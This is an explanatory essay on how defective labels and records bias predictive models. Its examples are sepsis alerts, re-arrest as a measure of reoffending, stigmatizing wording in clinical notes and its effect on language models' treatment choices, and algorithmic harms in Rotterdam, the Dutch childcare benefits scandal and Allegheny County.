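Epic trained its first sepsis model, released in 2018 and used in hospitals, on such labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its cases from hospital stays billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, said that Epic had in effect trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

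*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays. Singh's team defined sepsis by criteria close to those of US public health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic had reported results between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure that the Munich researchers used for their cancer model, and Singh's team found 0.63. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. Singh attributed the disagreement to differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, without calling Epic's analysis wrong.

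*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and reported a result similar to Michigan's, 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a sepsis prediction model's accuracy depended on doctors' own suspicions. Across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, the model scored 0.87 on all forecasts up to discharge and 0.62 on forecasts made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.47, no better than guessing, on forecasts that also came before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Such orders came before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases.

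Part of the fall may be because forecasts made earlier in a stay are based on less data. But the first model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment, and the resulting alert would give the doctor no new information.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when it built the first model. Hospitals can also adjust the new version using data from their own past patients.

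Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did almost as well (0.80 to 0.90) on forecasts made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. False alarms remained common, since at a setting that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

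The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, which they defined as staff ordering a culture and giving at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having had it, and a model that misses that patient is scored as correct. Alerts could also prompt doctors to order cultures and so create the label that makes the alert correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four systems had already been using the old model's alerts, so the comparison could not measure how having any alerts at all affects the label.

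### Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending

Courts have less to work with than hospitals when they want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) mentions COMPAS, a widely debated program that predicts reoffending, as an example of a model trained on a biased proxy, re-arrest. The formula for recording errors, with its rates of missed and false cases, also applies to re-arrest. The missed cases are reoffenders whom police never arrest, and the false cases are people whom police arrest although they have not reoffended.

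Suppose 40% of released people reoffend in each of two districts. In a heavily patrolled district, police arrest half of those who reoffend and 5% of those who do not, so 23% of all released people have a new arrest. In a lightly patrolled district, police arrest a quarter of those who reoffend and 1% of those who do not, so about 11% have a new arrest. A model that fits these records will rate people from the first district as about twice as dangerous. The records contain no clerical errors, so checking them against the arrests would not change the gap. If the forecasts also guide patrols, the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe can widen it.

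The gap between arrests and actual offending is probably widest for offences that police find mostly on patrol, such as drug crime, so re-arrest for a violent crime is likely to be a better stand-in than re-arrest for any crime. Supervision also matters, because someone who has to see a probation officer every week is more likely to be caught.

A model that predicts missed court dates, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, has a label close to the event it predicts, because the court itself records who failed to appear. A judge worried about violence cannot use this better label, since a defendant who attends every hearing may still be dangerous.

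### Labels that describe and labels that judge

A bail decision is also a judgement, and a forecast of re-arrest is at best a fact that bears on it. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether it matters if labels record facts or judgements. They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as short skirts in the dress code. For each rule, the team collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers label each one in each of two conditions.

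One set of workers marked whether each feature was present, without being told of any rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker marked any of the three features. Other workers read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically agree, but the first produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets.

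Subjective words such as "short" do not explain the difference, because they were equally vague for both sets of workers. The difference also remained when the researchers told the describing workers what the setting was. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer would count against someone, but they did not test this.

Models trained on the descriptions predicted more rule violations than models trained on the judgements, and more often predicted them for items that human judges had passed. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomising 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data. The experiment used simple rules and workers from a single website, so the size of the effect in a court or benefit office could be quite different.

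Archives contain both kinds of label. A benefit office's file may give a claimant's income and also record a penalty the office imposed. In a clerk's minute, "defendant not present" is a description, while "charges refused" is a prosecutor's judgement. A developer who wants to automate penalties could train a model on past penalties or apply the rule to the recorded facts. The experiment suggests that the second method would penalise more people.

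The facts officials record might not be comparable to the workers' descriptions of features, because the workers knew of no rule and officials usually do. A caseworker who wants to be lenient can describe a late form as "received", and one who wants to impose a penalty can write up the lateness in detail. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many administrative decisions come without reasons, which officials supply only if someone challenges them. Officials select the facts in such a file to support a decision already made, so those facts are closer to judgements than to the workers' descriptions.

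A model trained on past judgements will copy any prejudice in them. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements under conditions that limit bias, though they acknowledge that this costs much more than reusing old ones. A cheaper step is to test the model against fresh judgements about the kinds of cases it will be used on, which at least shows whether it is too harsh.

### Asking patients where it hurts

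Changing the label can also make a model fairer than the experts whose records it would otherwise copy. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues studied knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down. Doctors grade the damage from an X-ray, but patients from underserved groups report more pain than others with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, causes the extra pain, or the grade misses something inside it.

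A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would miss the same things, so Pierson and colleagues trained theirs to predict from the X-ray alone how much pain patients reported. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, all from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it.

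They then compared the pain of patients whose knees had the same severity, first by the doctors' grade and then by the model's prediction. The racial gap in pain was much smaller with the prediction. Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the extra pain comes from damage that shows in the X-ray but not in the grade. Since grades influence who gets a knee replacement, they argued that better grades could help underserved patients get treatment. They attributed the improvement to the racial and economic diversity of the people in the training data, so the new label might not have been enough with a less diverse group.

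One reason for caution is that a knee X-ray can contain information unrelated to the knee. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) found that a network could identify which clinic had taken an X-ray in the same collection with over 95% accuracy. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models on the collection that "predicted" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. If patients at some clinics report more pain and those clinics see more Black patients, a model could shrink the racial gap by recognising the clinic, without finding any damage. Neither study tested Pierson's model, so they show only that such a shortcut is possible with this collection.

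Measurements can also sometimes replace a clinician's opinion. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, built models to predict childhood obesity at a Philadelphia hospital. Their label came from measured height and weight, so it did not depend on whether a doctor had chosen to code obesity. The models did somewhat better for Black children and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers attributed this to higher rates of the illnesses that predict obesity in those groups. They did not train a comparison model on diagnosis codes, so the study cannot show how much the measured label helped.

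Requiring measured labels also reduces the amount of usable data. In the study, only 4,843 of the original 49,694 pairs of obese and healthy children had the necessary measurements at two consecutive visits.

### When the institution has only the stand-in

Pierson and colleagues could replace the X-ray grade with patients' reported pain as the label because a research study had already collected those reports. An ordinary hospital has the X-ray and the grade, and perhaps a remark about pain in a note. It could use their model, but it would need to ask some of its own patients about their pain to check that the model works on its X-rays.

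An institution can sometimes get a better label out of the data it has. An insurer can separate emergency and hospital costs from the rest if it stored what each bill was for, not just yearly totals. In the experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues, using only those costs as the label raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the way to the share reached when the label was chronic illnesses.

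If no existing record contains the quantity a model should predict, somebody has to measure it, but only in a sample of people. Suppose a hospital has only billing codes for diabetes and wants to know what share of true cases the codes miss in a certain group. To estimate a share of around 40% to within five percentage points, it needs about 400 people who have the disease. To find them, it must give blood tests to about 1,300 people chosen at random if 30% of the group has diabetes, or about 40,000 if 1% does, so sampling becomes impractical for rare diseases. The hospital would also need a separate sample for each group it wanted to compare.

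Data on the stand-in alone don't show that a sample is necessary. The cost algorithm's forecasts matched actual costs for both Black and white patients, and the bias became visible only when researchers compared the scores with data on health.

There is no direct test for undetected crime, as there is for some illnesses. A court could survey released people in confidence about offences they had committed, as health surveys ask about drug use, but people may not admit to serious crimes, and some groups may trust the promise of confidence less than others. If a court cannot find a better label, it can at least describe the model's output as a probability of re-arrest, so that judges know what the number means. That leaves the ranking unchanged and relies on judges to allow for uneven policing in each case. Judges may correct little, since the doctors in the cost study barely changed who got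 into the programme even though they could see details of each patient's health.

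## Judgements carried in the wording of notes

Much of what a doctor learns from a patient's file is in colleagues' words, and those words can pass on an opinion of the patient along with the facts. Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or belittles the person it describes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, sort it into three types and pair slanted sentences with neutral ones:

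| Type | What the wording does | Slanted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Questions the patient's account | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | Puts a bad result down to personal failings and ignores obstacles | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | Uses contemptuous terms or stereotypes | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | After reading up on his symptoms, "he believes he may have fibromyalgia" |

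Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller, and fibromyalgia is a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm.

The two sentences in a pair do not always state the same facts. In the oxycodone pair, "frequently" becomes "sometimes", and the neutral version omits that the patient runs out early. In another pair, "poor effort with range of motion testing" becomes "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort", which is a different explanation of what the examiner saw. Punctuation can also slant a note. One sentence mentions a man's "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and the quotation marks alone suggest he is making excuses.

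### Why estimates run from 0.6% to 59%

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes from one large American hospital. After adjustment for patient and writer characteristics, notes on Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain it than notes on white patients, a relative increase of about 27%.

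Some later figures are far higher. *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (Weiner, Lo and colleagues, 2023) examined notes on patients with substance-related diagnoses. Its figures ranged from 42.8% to 59.1% across first examinations, consultations and discharge summaries, according to *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025).

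The choice of patients explains little of the gap. Himmelstein and colleagues also looked separately at patients with substance use disorder and found stigmatizing language about substance use in only 3.4% of 6,197 notes. Both teams took their words from guidance by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, so they must have counted differently. "Abuse" appeared 3,478 times in those notes, yet only 209 notes were counted as stigmatizing. If each "abuse" had been in a separate note and all those notes had been counted, the share would have been 56%, within the range of the later study. "Failure" appeared 25,899 times in the full sample, presumably often in phrases such as "heart failure", so the 2.5% cannot include every note with a listed word.

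Results also depend on whether researchers count notes or patients. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes from New York's public hospitals for nine terms that are almost always negative, such as "belligerent" and "hysterical". The terms appeared in 0.6% of notes but in the files of 3.1% of patients, because a patient is counted if even one note contains a term. Healio's *Stigmatizing language prevalent in clinical notes of patients with opioid use disorder* (2024) also reports a share of patients, with 84.4% of 2,700 having at least one stigmatizing term in their records.

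Long word lists raise the figures further. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 251 terms and found at least one in 24.0% of 66,297 sections of finished outpatient notes. More than a quarter of the matches were the word "control". The list also includes "believes", so it would flag the neutral sentence about fibromyalgia in the table above. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a match in 21.5% of intensive care notes using 33 terms, including "compliant" and "adherent", which usually describe a patient who follows advice.

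Counting listed words can mislead because their meaning depends on context. For example, "difficult" describes a delivery in "difficult extraction" but a patient who gives a poor account of the illness in "difficult historian". In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge short passages around listed words, including words of praise. The clinicians rated 54% of the passages from obstetric notes as neutral and 19% as stigmatizing. For passages from another hospital's discharge summaries, the figures were 60% and 27%.

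The racial gap appears in several studies but not all. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine studies, one of which found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having a negative descriptor in their records. But in the New York public hospitals, the share was slightly higher for white patients (4.7%) than for Black patients (4.1%), and about half as high for Hispanic patients (2.1%). *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* reports that Black patients had higher odds than white patients of stigmatizing language, and also of language that respects a patient's choices, which a study counting only negative words would miss.

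### Training a model on slanted notes

Slanted wording in notes can affect a model during training, or later, when a hospital gives such notes to the trained model. Early research focused on training.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could identify a patient's race from nursing notes after they deleted explicit mentions of it. The notes covered about 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing, their best model scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When they also deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race, the Boston score was still 0.73. Forty-two doctors, who each read ten of the notes, identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

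Most of the words that revealed a patient's race were descriptive, such as "sickle" (for sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients), "kosher", "bruising" and "reddened". Nurses may notice bruises and redness less easily on dark skin, so differences in how often those words appear may point to missed care. A few words were closer to judgements, such as "demanding", which appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients in New York. Deleting every judgemental word would therefore remove only a small part of the evidence of race.

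Adam and colleagues then simulated the harm this could do. They assigned an imaginary condition to half of 4,028 real patients and invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions learned to recommend treatment less often for Black patients. A gap of 10 percentage points in the invented decisions produced a gap of 3 points in the recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10. The unfairness came from the treatment decisions, which served as labels, while the notes only helped the model identify which patients were Black. The cost algorithm similarly disadvantaged Black patients without having race as an input.

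Liu and colleagues tested whether deleting slanted words from the training data helps. They trained a transformer on intensive-care notes from the same Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would die during the stay, once on the original notes and once with the 33 listed words removed. They built the model from scratch because many ready-made clinical models had already been trained on these notes.

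They compared the models by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that were real with the share of real cases the model found. With the original notes from the first 24 hours of each stay, the score was 64.11% for white patients and 61.14% for Black patients, a gap of 2.97 percentage points. After the deletion, the gap was 0.05 points.

Other figures in the same experiment make this result look less secure. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, was already higher for Black patients, and the difference grew from 2.34 to 2.87 points. Over the whole stay, the original gap in F1 was only 0.69 points. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the slanted words of clinicians who shared many patients with other clinicians, Black patients ended up 4.67 points ahead in the 24-hour data, a larger gap than the original one and in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues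 give no margins of error for the comparison, and only about 7% of the notes are for Black patients, so chance may have produced part of these swings.

Another test separated the effects of race and wording. Adding "Pt is an African American" to every test note cut the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted from 46.3% to 40.6%, while adding "Pt is a Caucasian" left it at 46.0%. Adding a history of "drug abuse" to these sentences lowered the share by a further 4.1 points in the notes labelled African American and 4.6 points in those labelled Caucasian. The phrase therefore made the model worse for both groups without widening the gap between them.

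These experiments used older kinds of models. The best one in the race study relied on word counts, and the mortality model was trained only on one hospital's notes. Researchers have since turned mostly to large language models, which are trained on much broader text, and to detecting slanted wording in context.

### Giving slanted notes to a finished model

Huang and colleagues tested nine large language models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers wrote notes on invented patients with four conditions: sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain; obesity with knee pain; cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver; and fibromyalgia. Each note had a neutral version and versions with between 1 and 21 slanted phrases, all with the same vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender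 and, except in the sickle cell case, race, to make 128 variants of each version.

The model had to choose one of four treatments, which scored 0 points for the least care, 50 for either middle option and 100 for the most care. In the sickle cell case, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a large dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone.

All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes were slanted. A single slanted phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and more phrases produced larger shifts. Phrases expressing doubt reduced treatment most. The reduction was largest for fibromyalgia patients, perhaps because no test result contradicted the doubt. Wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender or age, so an evaluation that changed only those details would have missed most of the problem.

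The score measures how much care a model chose, not whether the choice was right, and a large dose of hydromorphone is not the best answer for every patient in pain. The neutral and slanted notes also differed in content, not just tone. "Poor effort" in place of "limited by discomfort" is some evidence that the joint is less damaged. Part of the shift may therefore be a reasonable response to the claims in the note, and the experiment cannot separate that part from prejudice.

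Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the shift but did not remove it. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language first worked less well. They concluded that models have trouble recognising slanted language even though it influences their choices. Another possibility is that the rewritten notes kept some of the judgements as facts, because they had instructed the model to preserve all objective clinical information.

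The researchers describe the models as having inherited human biases, but their experiment does not establish where the models learned them, because it changed the notes the models read and not their training data. The models could have learned that "claims" and "insists" express doubt from ordinary English, without training on hospital records. Models can also learn prejudice from other text. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which language models trained on scientific articles were asked to complete clinical notes on violent patients. In the completed notes, Black patients tended to be sent to prison and white patients to hospital.

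To test whether a hospital's notes cause a model to react to slanted wording, a developer could train two copies of the model, one with the notes and one without, and give both the same cases in neutral and slanted wording. If both copies reacted equally to the slanted wording, cleaning the hospital's archive before training would not solve the problem. The hospital would have to address the wording of the notes that the model reads each day.

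### Finding slanted wording by machine

Either kind of cleaning requires software that can detect biased wording. Some recent detectors take context into account and do well on text similar to their training data. Landi and colleagues trained one on obstetric notes from a New York hospital system, and it reached an F1 score of 0.96 on other notes from the same source. Its score fell below 0.70 on discharge summaries from Boston that covered many specialties.

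Chen and colleagues found that a developer may not need many labelled examples. A general language model given 32 of them in its instructions scored 0.901, compared with 0.931 for a model trained on 3,543. However, both teams tested their detectors on passages that a keyword search had already picked out, so the scores do not measure how well the detectors would find slanted sentences that contain no listed word.

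False alarms matter more when slanted notes are rare. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The most accurate set-up caught 94.1% of slanted notes but cleared only 47.4% of neutral ones. Applied to 1,000 notes of which 25 are slanted, it would flag about 24 slanted notes and 513 neutral ones. Automatic deletion would affect about 20 times as many neutral notes as slanted ones. If half of the notes were slanted, nearly two thirds of the flagged notes would be slanted.

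Clinicians' routine editing does not remove the wording either. In outpatient notes first drafted by AI scribes, Zhou and colleagues found that the share of sections with a listed term rose from 21.4% to 24.0% after clinicians edited the drafts. Many of the added words, such as "states" and "declined", are often harmless, but clinicians also added "unreliable" and "poor historian".

Hospitals can change some wording in the templates that staff use for notes, as New York's public hospitals are doing by replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse". This requires no detector and affects every later note written from the template. Older notes will keep the old term, so a model trained on both could treat the new wording as a change in patients.

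### Would deleting the words lose information?

Words such as "noncompliant" can carry clinical information. If a patient's blood sugar is high because she has not been taking her insulin, a doctor who does not know this may prescribe a larger dose, which could be dangerous if she then takes all of it. Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledged that doctors may find it hard to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence".

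Deleting a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning. One of Himmelstein and colleagues' examples is "Patient refused diabetic diet". The list that Liu and colleagues used includes "refused", and deleting that word leaves "Patient diabetic diet", which suggests the patient is on the diet.

The mortality experiment only partly supports the view that slanted words are noise. When Liu and colleagues deleted listed words from the test notes alone, the trained model caught slightly more deaths (58.3% instead of 57.3%), while deleting random words made no difference. But when they deleted the listed words from the training data, the overall F1 score for the first 24 hours hardly changed (64.16% and 64.13%). For whole stays, F1 rose by 1.68 points, while recall, the share of true cases the model catches, fell by 2.23 points.

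In the case the researchers examined most closely, a patient lost consciousness in a fall, was described as "combative" on waking, and later died. When the researchers hid the word "combative", the model's predicted probability of death rose from 48.2% to 59.8%. They took this as a sign that the word misleads the model. But agitation after a blow to the head can be a symptom of brain injury. The model may have learned the wrong meaning from notes on other patients, in which case a better model would use the word correctly.

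A judgement can also help predict an outcome without being true. *Use of nonstigmatizing language is associated with improved outcomes*, a study of people admitted to four American health systems with infections from injecting opioids, links the wording of discharge summaries to how patients fared. Patients whose doctors write respectfully may be less ill, or they may receive better care. In the second case, slanted wording would help a model predict bad outcomes because it marks patients whom staff treat worse. A hospital could use such a model to find neglected patients, but using it to decide who gets treatment could harm them.

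Comparing original notes with notes that lack certain words cannot show whether the useful information is in the judgement or the fact it was based on, because deletion removes both. A better experiment would add a third version, in which clinicians replace each judgement with the observation behind it, such as "missed insulin on four days because she could not afford it". The developer would train the same model several times on each version and compare the scores for each group of patients. The model should predict an outcome that depends on taking medicine, such as an emergency admission for diabetes. If the model did as well with the rewritten notes as with the originals, and worse with the notes that lacked the words, the useful information would be in the facts. Rewriting would then be the better remedy, though clinicians could do it only where the observation was in the file or they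 remembered it.

If the original notes did best, the judgements would be improving the results, and the developer would need to know whether they were accurate. Pharmacy records could help, since they show who collected their medicine. If doctors call Black patients noncompliant after fewer missed prescriptions than they do white patients, a model that relies on the word will underrate how well Black patients follow their treatment.

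## When a harm can be traced to the record

A model that underrates how well Black patients follow their treatment harms a patient only if someone acts on its output. To prove that a record caused such a harm, an investigator has to establish five premises:

1. The record was defective for this use.
2. The model learned the defect.
3. A decision followed the model's output.
4. The decision left a person worse off.
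5. A sound record, or a human reader of the same record, would have led to a different decision.

A record without errors can still be defective for a particular use, such as when a developer treats an accurate arrest file as a measure of crime. Tracing a harm to its source involves two comparisons. Comparing the outcome with what a sound record would have produced shows whether the record caused the harm. Comparing it with what a human reader would have decided shows whether the model made things worse. If an official with the same file would have made the same decision, the defective record harmed the person, but withdrawing the model would not have helped.

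Evidence about a group often cannot settle one person's case. Suppose a benefit office checks 10% of a group's files each year, and a faulty model raises the figure to 20%. Half of the people checked would have been checked without the model, and nobody can tell which half. If the office has staff for only a fixed number of checks, it also checks fewer people in other groups, so the model mainly changes who is harmed.

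The study of the cost algorithm nearly met all five premises, but it could only simulate how many Black patients had lost a place in the programme. More evidence exists about actual decisions by welfare offices and child protection agencies, because inquiries, courts and journalists have examined them.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them each year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to choose many of the people it investigated. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model, its code and its training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what the group did with this material.

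The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 variables on language, and caseworkers' own assessments, including comments on people's appearance. The software combined the results of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, into a score between 0 and 1. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits after the model selected them.

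The training data was weak because it mixed people the city had picked at random with people selected through an anonymous tip or a themed investigation, such as one of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city picked at random.

Mixing cases from tips with cases from themed investigations can make groups appear to differ when they do not. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, and that tips prove right half of the time, while themed investigations find something in a fifth of cases. If 80 of 100 investigated women came in through tips and 20 through themes, 44 of them will be labelled "yes fraud". If the proportions are reversed for men, only 26 of 100 will be. A model trained on these labels will rate women as riskier. Braun and colleagues describe the same mechanism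 without a numerical example, but they could not tell which groups it had affected in Rotterdam.

Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, nearly three times as much as the next one, and younger people scored higher.

Some gaps in the files also affected the scores. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments under headings such as "attitude" for people with poor Dutch, and a missing comment slightly raised the score of a migrant worker profile the journalists had constructed. Many people had the language code "0", which the city admitted it did not understand, and the model flagged them more often than average.

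To isolate the effect of an input, Braun and colleagues copied the training data and changed that input for everyone. When they gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first. More than half of the people flagged in the first copy were therefore not flagged in the second, although nothing else about them had changed. By the same method, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. A copy in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many flags as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

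These experiments show that the model responded to language and gender, but not that the response was a learned defect, because the groups might have differed in how often they broke the rules. Rotterdam counted an unreported change in a person's household or finances as a breach, and someone who cannot read the city's letters may well miss the duty to report one. Braun and colleagues could not check for such a difference, because the city withheld the labels and they did not know which people it had picked at random. The city had the labels and knew who had been picked at random.

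According to internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found something, about 32 in 100 did, compared with 21 in 100 under random selection, and nothing was found on the other 68 people. An outside reviewer whom the journalists consulted called the model's ranking "essentially random guessing".

People who had broken no rule but went through a home visit have the strongest claim to have been harmed. But the city would have visited some of them without the model, since it also used random draws and themed investigations. For people who lost benefits, an investigator made a finding after the model scored them and before the loss, and some of those findings were presumably correct.

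Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. WIRED, which published the investigation with Lighthouse Reports, also reported that outside auditors had found residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The case that the model learned a defect is therefore good but incomplete, because nobody has published evidence identifying a person whom a sound record would have spared.

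### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare allowance, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. During the 2010s the tax office treated many parents who received it as fraudsters, often over small mistakes, and demanded the money back. Official documents give a more mixed account of the scandal than the common description of it as the work of an algorithm.

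The Dutch government told parliament that between April 2013 and November 2019 the office used a risk model to choose which new or changed applications an employee should examine by hand. Employees then decided whether the parents were entitled to the money. The payment system also contained written rules based on the legislation.

The risk model was at least partly learned. At a hearing of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2023), a consultant who had worked on the project said that part of the assignment was to help make the existing model "self-learning". DutchNews.nl (2021) reported from an Amnesty International investigation that the model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Amnesty called this racial profiling. The citizenship entries may all have been correct, but the fault was in treating citizenship as a sign of a wrong application.

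Removing citizenship alone would not have been enough. A report published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), describes an April 2022 analysis that found another indicator, "age-BSN" (named after the citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. The group chosen for manual checks often contained people who were single, had low incomes and were not Dutch nationals.

The scores are harder to connect to the losses. The same report cites the accountants PwC, who found that using the model in joint programmes with other agencies had not directly led to corrections or stopped payments, but this finding covers only one use of the scores. For the main use, the government pointed out that a high score alone is little evidence of what happened to a family, and that one has to look at the applications employees actually checked.

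The severity of the harm came from laws and officials. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Tweede Kamer, 2024), concluded that wrong choices in designing, introducing and applying legislation laid the basis for much of the misery, and that the state treated people who made a small mistake as fraudsters. Under such a regime, random selection would also have ruined families. The model probably made it more likely that those families were poor, single-parent or foreign. That is a serious wrong, but removing the model would not have ended the scandal.

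The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing of personal data in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It did not have to show that any particular family lost money because of a score. In January 2025, more than five years after the office stopped using the model, members of parliament were still asking for what DG Toeslagen (2025), the ministry's benefits directorate, called in a letter an ultimate attempt to reconstruct how the model came about.

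### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score calls to its child protection hotline since August 2016. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years if staff investigate the call. It uses county records, including earlier calls, jail and probation records, birth records and, in some versions, mental health services and welfare benefits. Race is not an input. The staff who screen calls see a score from 1 to 20. If a household with a child under 16 scores 18 or more, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. Staff do not use the tool for allegations of abuse, because state law requires the county to investigate all of those.

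The county gave data and model weights to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU audited a version in use in 2021 and reported in *The Devil is in the Details* that 33% of Black households fell into the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households. The tool shows one result per household, based on the child with the highest score. A family whose three children score 5, 10 and 18 counts as high-risk, even if the call was about the child who scored 5.

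The records contribute to the gap. In 27% of calls about Black households, someone in the household had been in the juvenile probation system, compared with 9% of calls about other households, and the model counted this no matter how old the case was. When the auditors retrained the model without the probation data, its score on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is guessing, barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with probation records that it labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%.

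The county's files also leave out people who can pay for private care. A parent who sees a private therapist has no entry in the public mental health data, but one who uses public services does. The auditors found pairs of people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a recorded history of using these services, and that history added up to three points to the score. Three points would raise a family's score from 15, where the screener is free to decide whether to investigate, to 18, where investigation is the default.

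The label records an action by the county, the removal of a child, so it has the same weakness as re-arrest used as a measure of crime. The tool can also influence removals, because the county is much more likely to remove a child whose family it investigates. Investigators and caseworkers who handle a case after the hotline do not see the score, which limits this effect but does not eliminate it.

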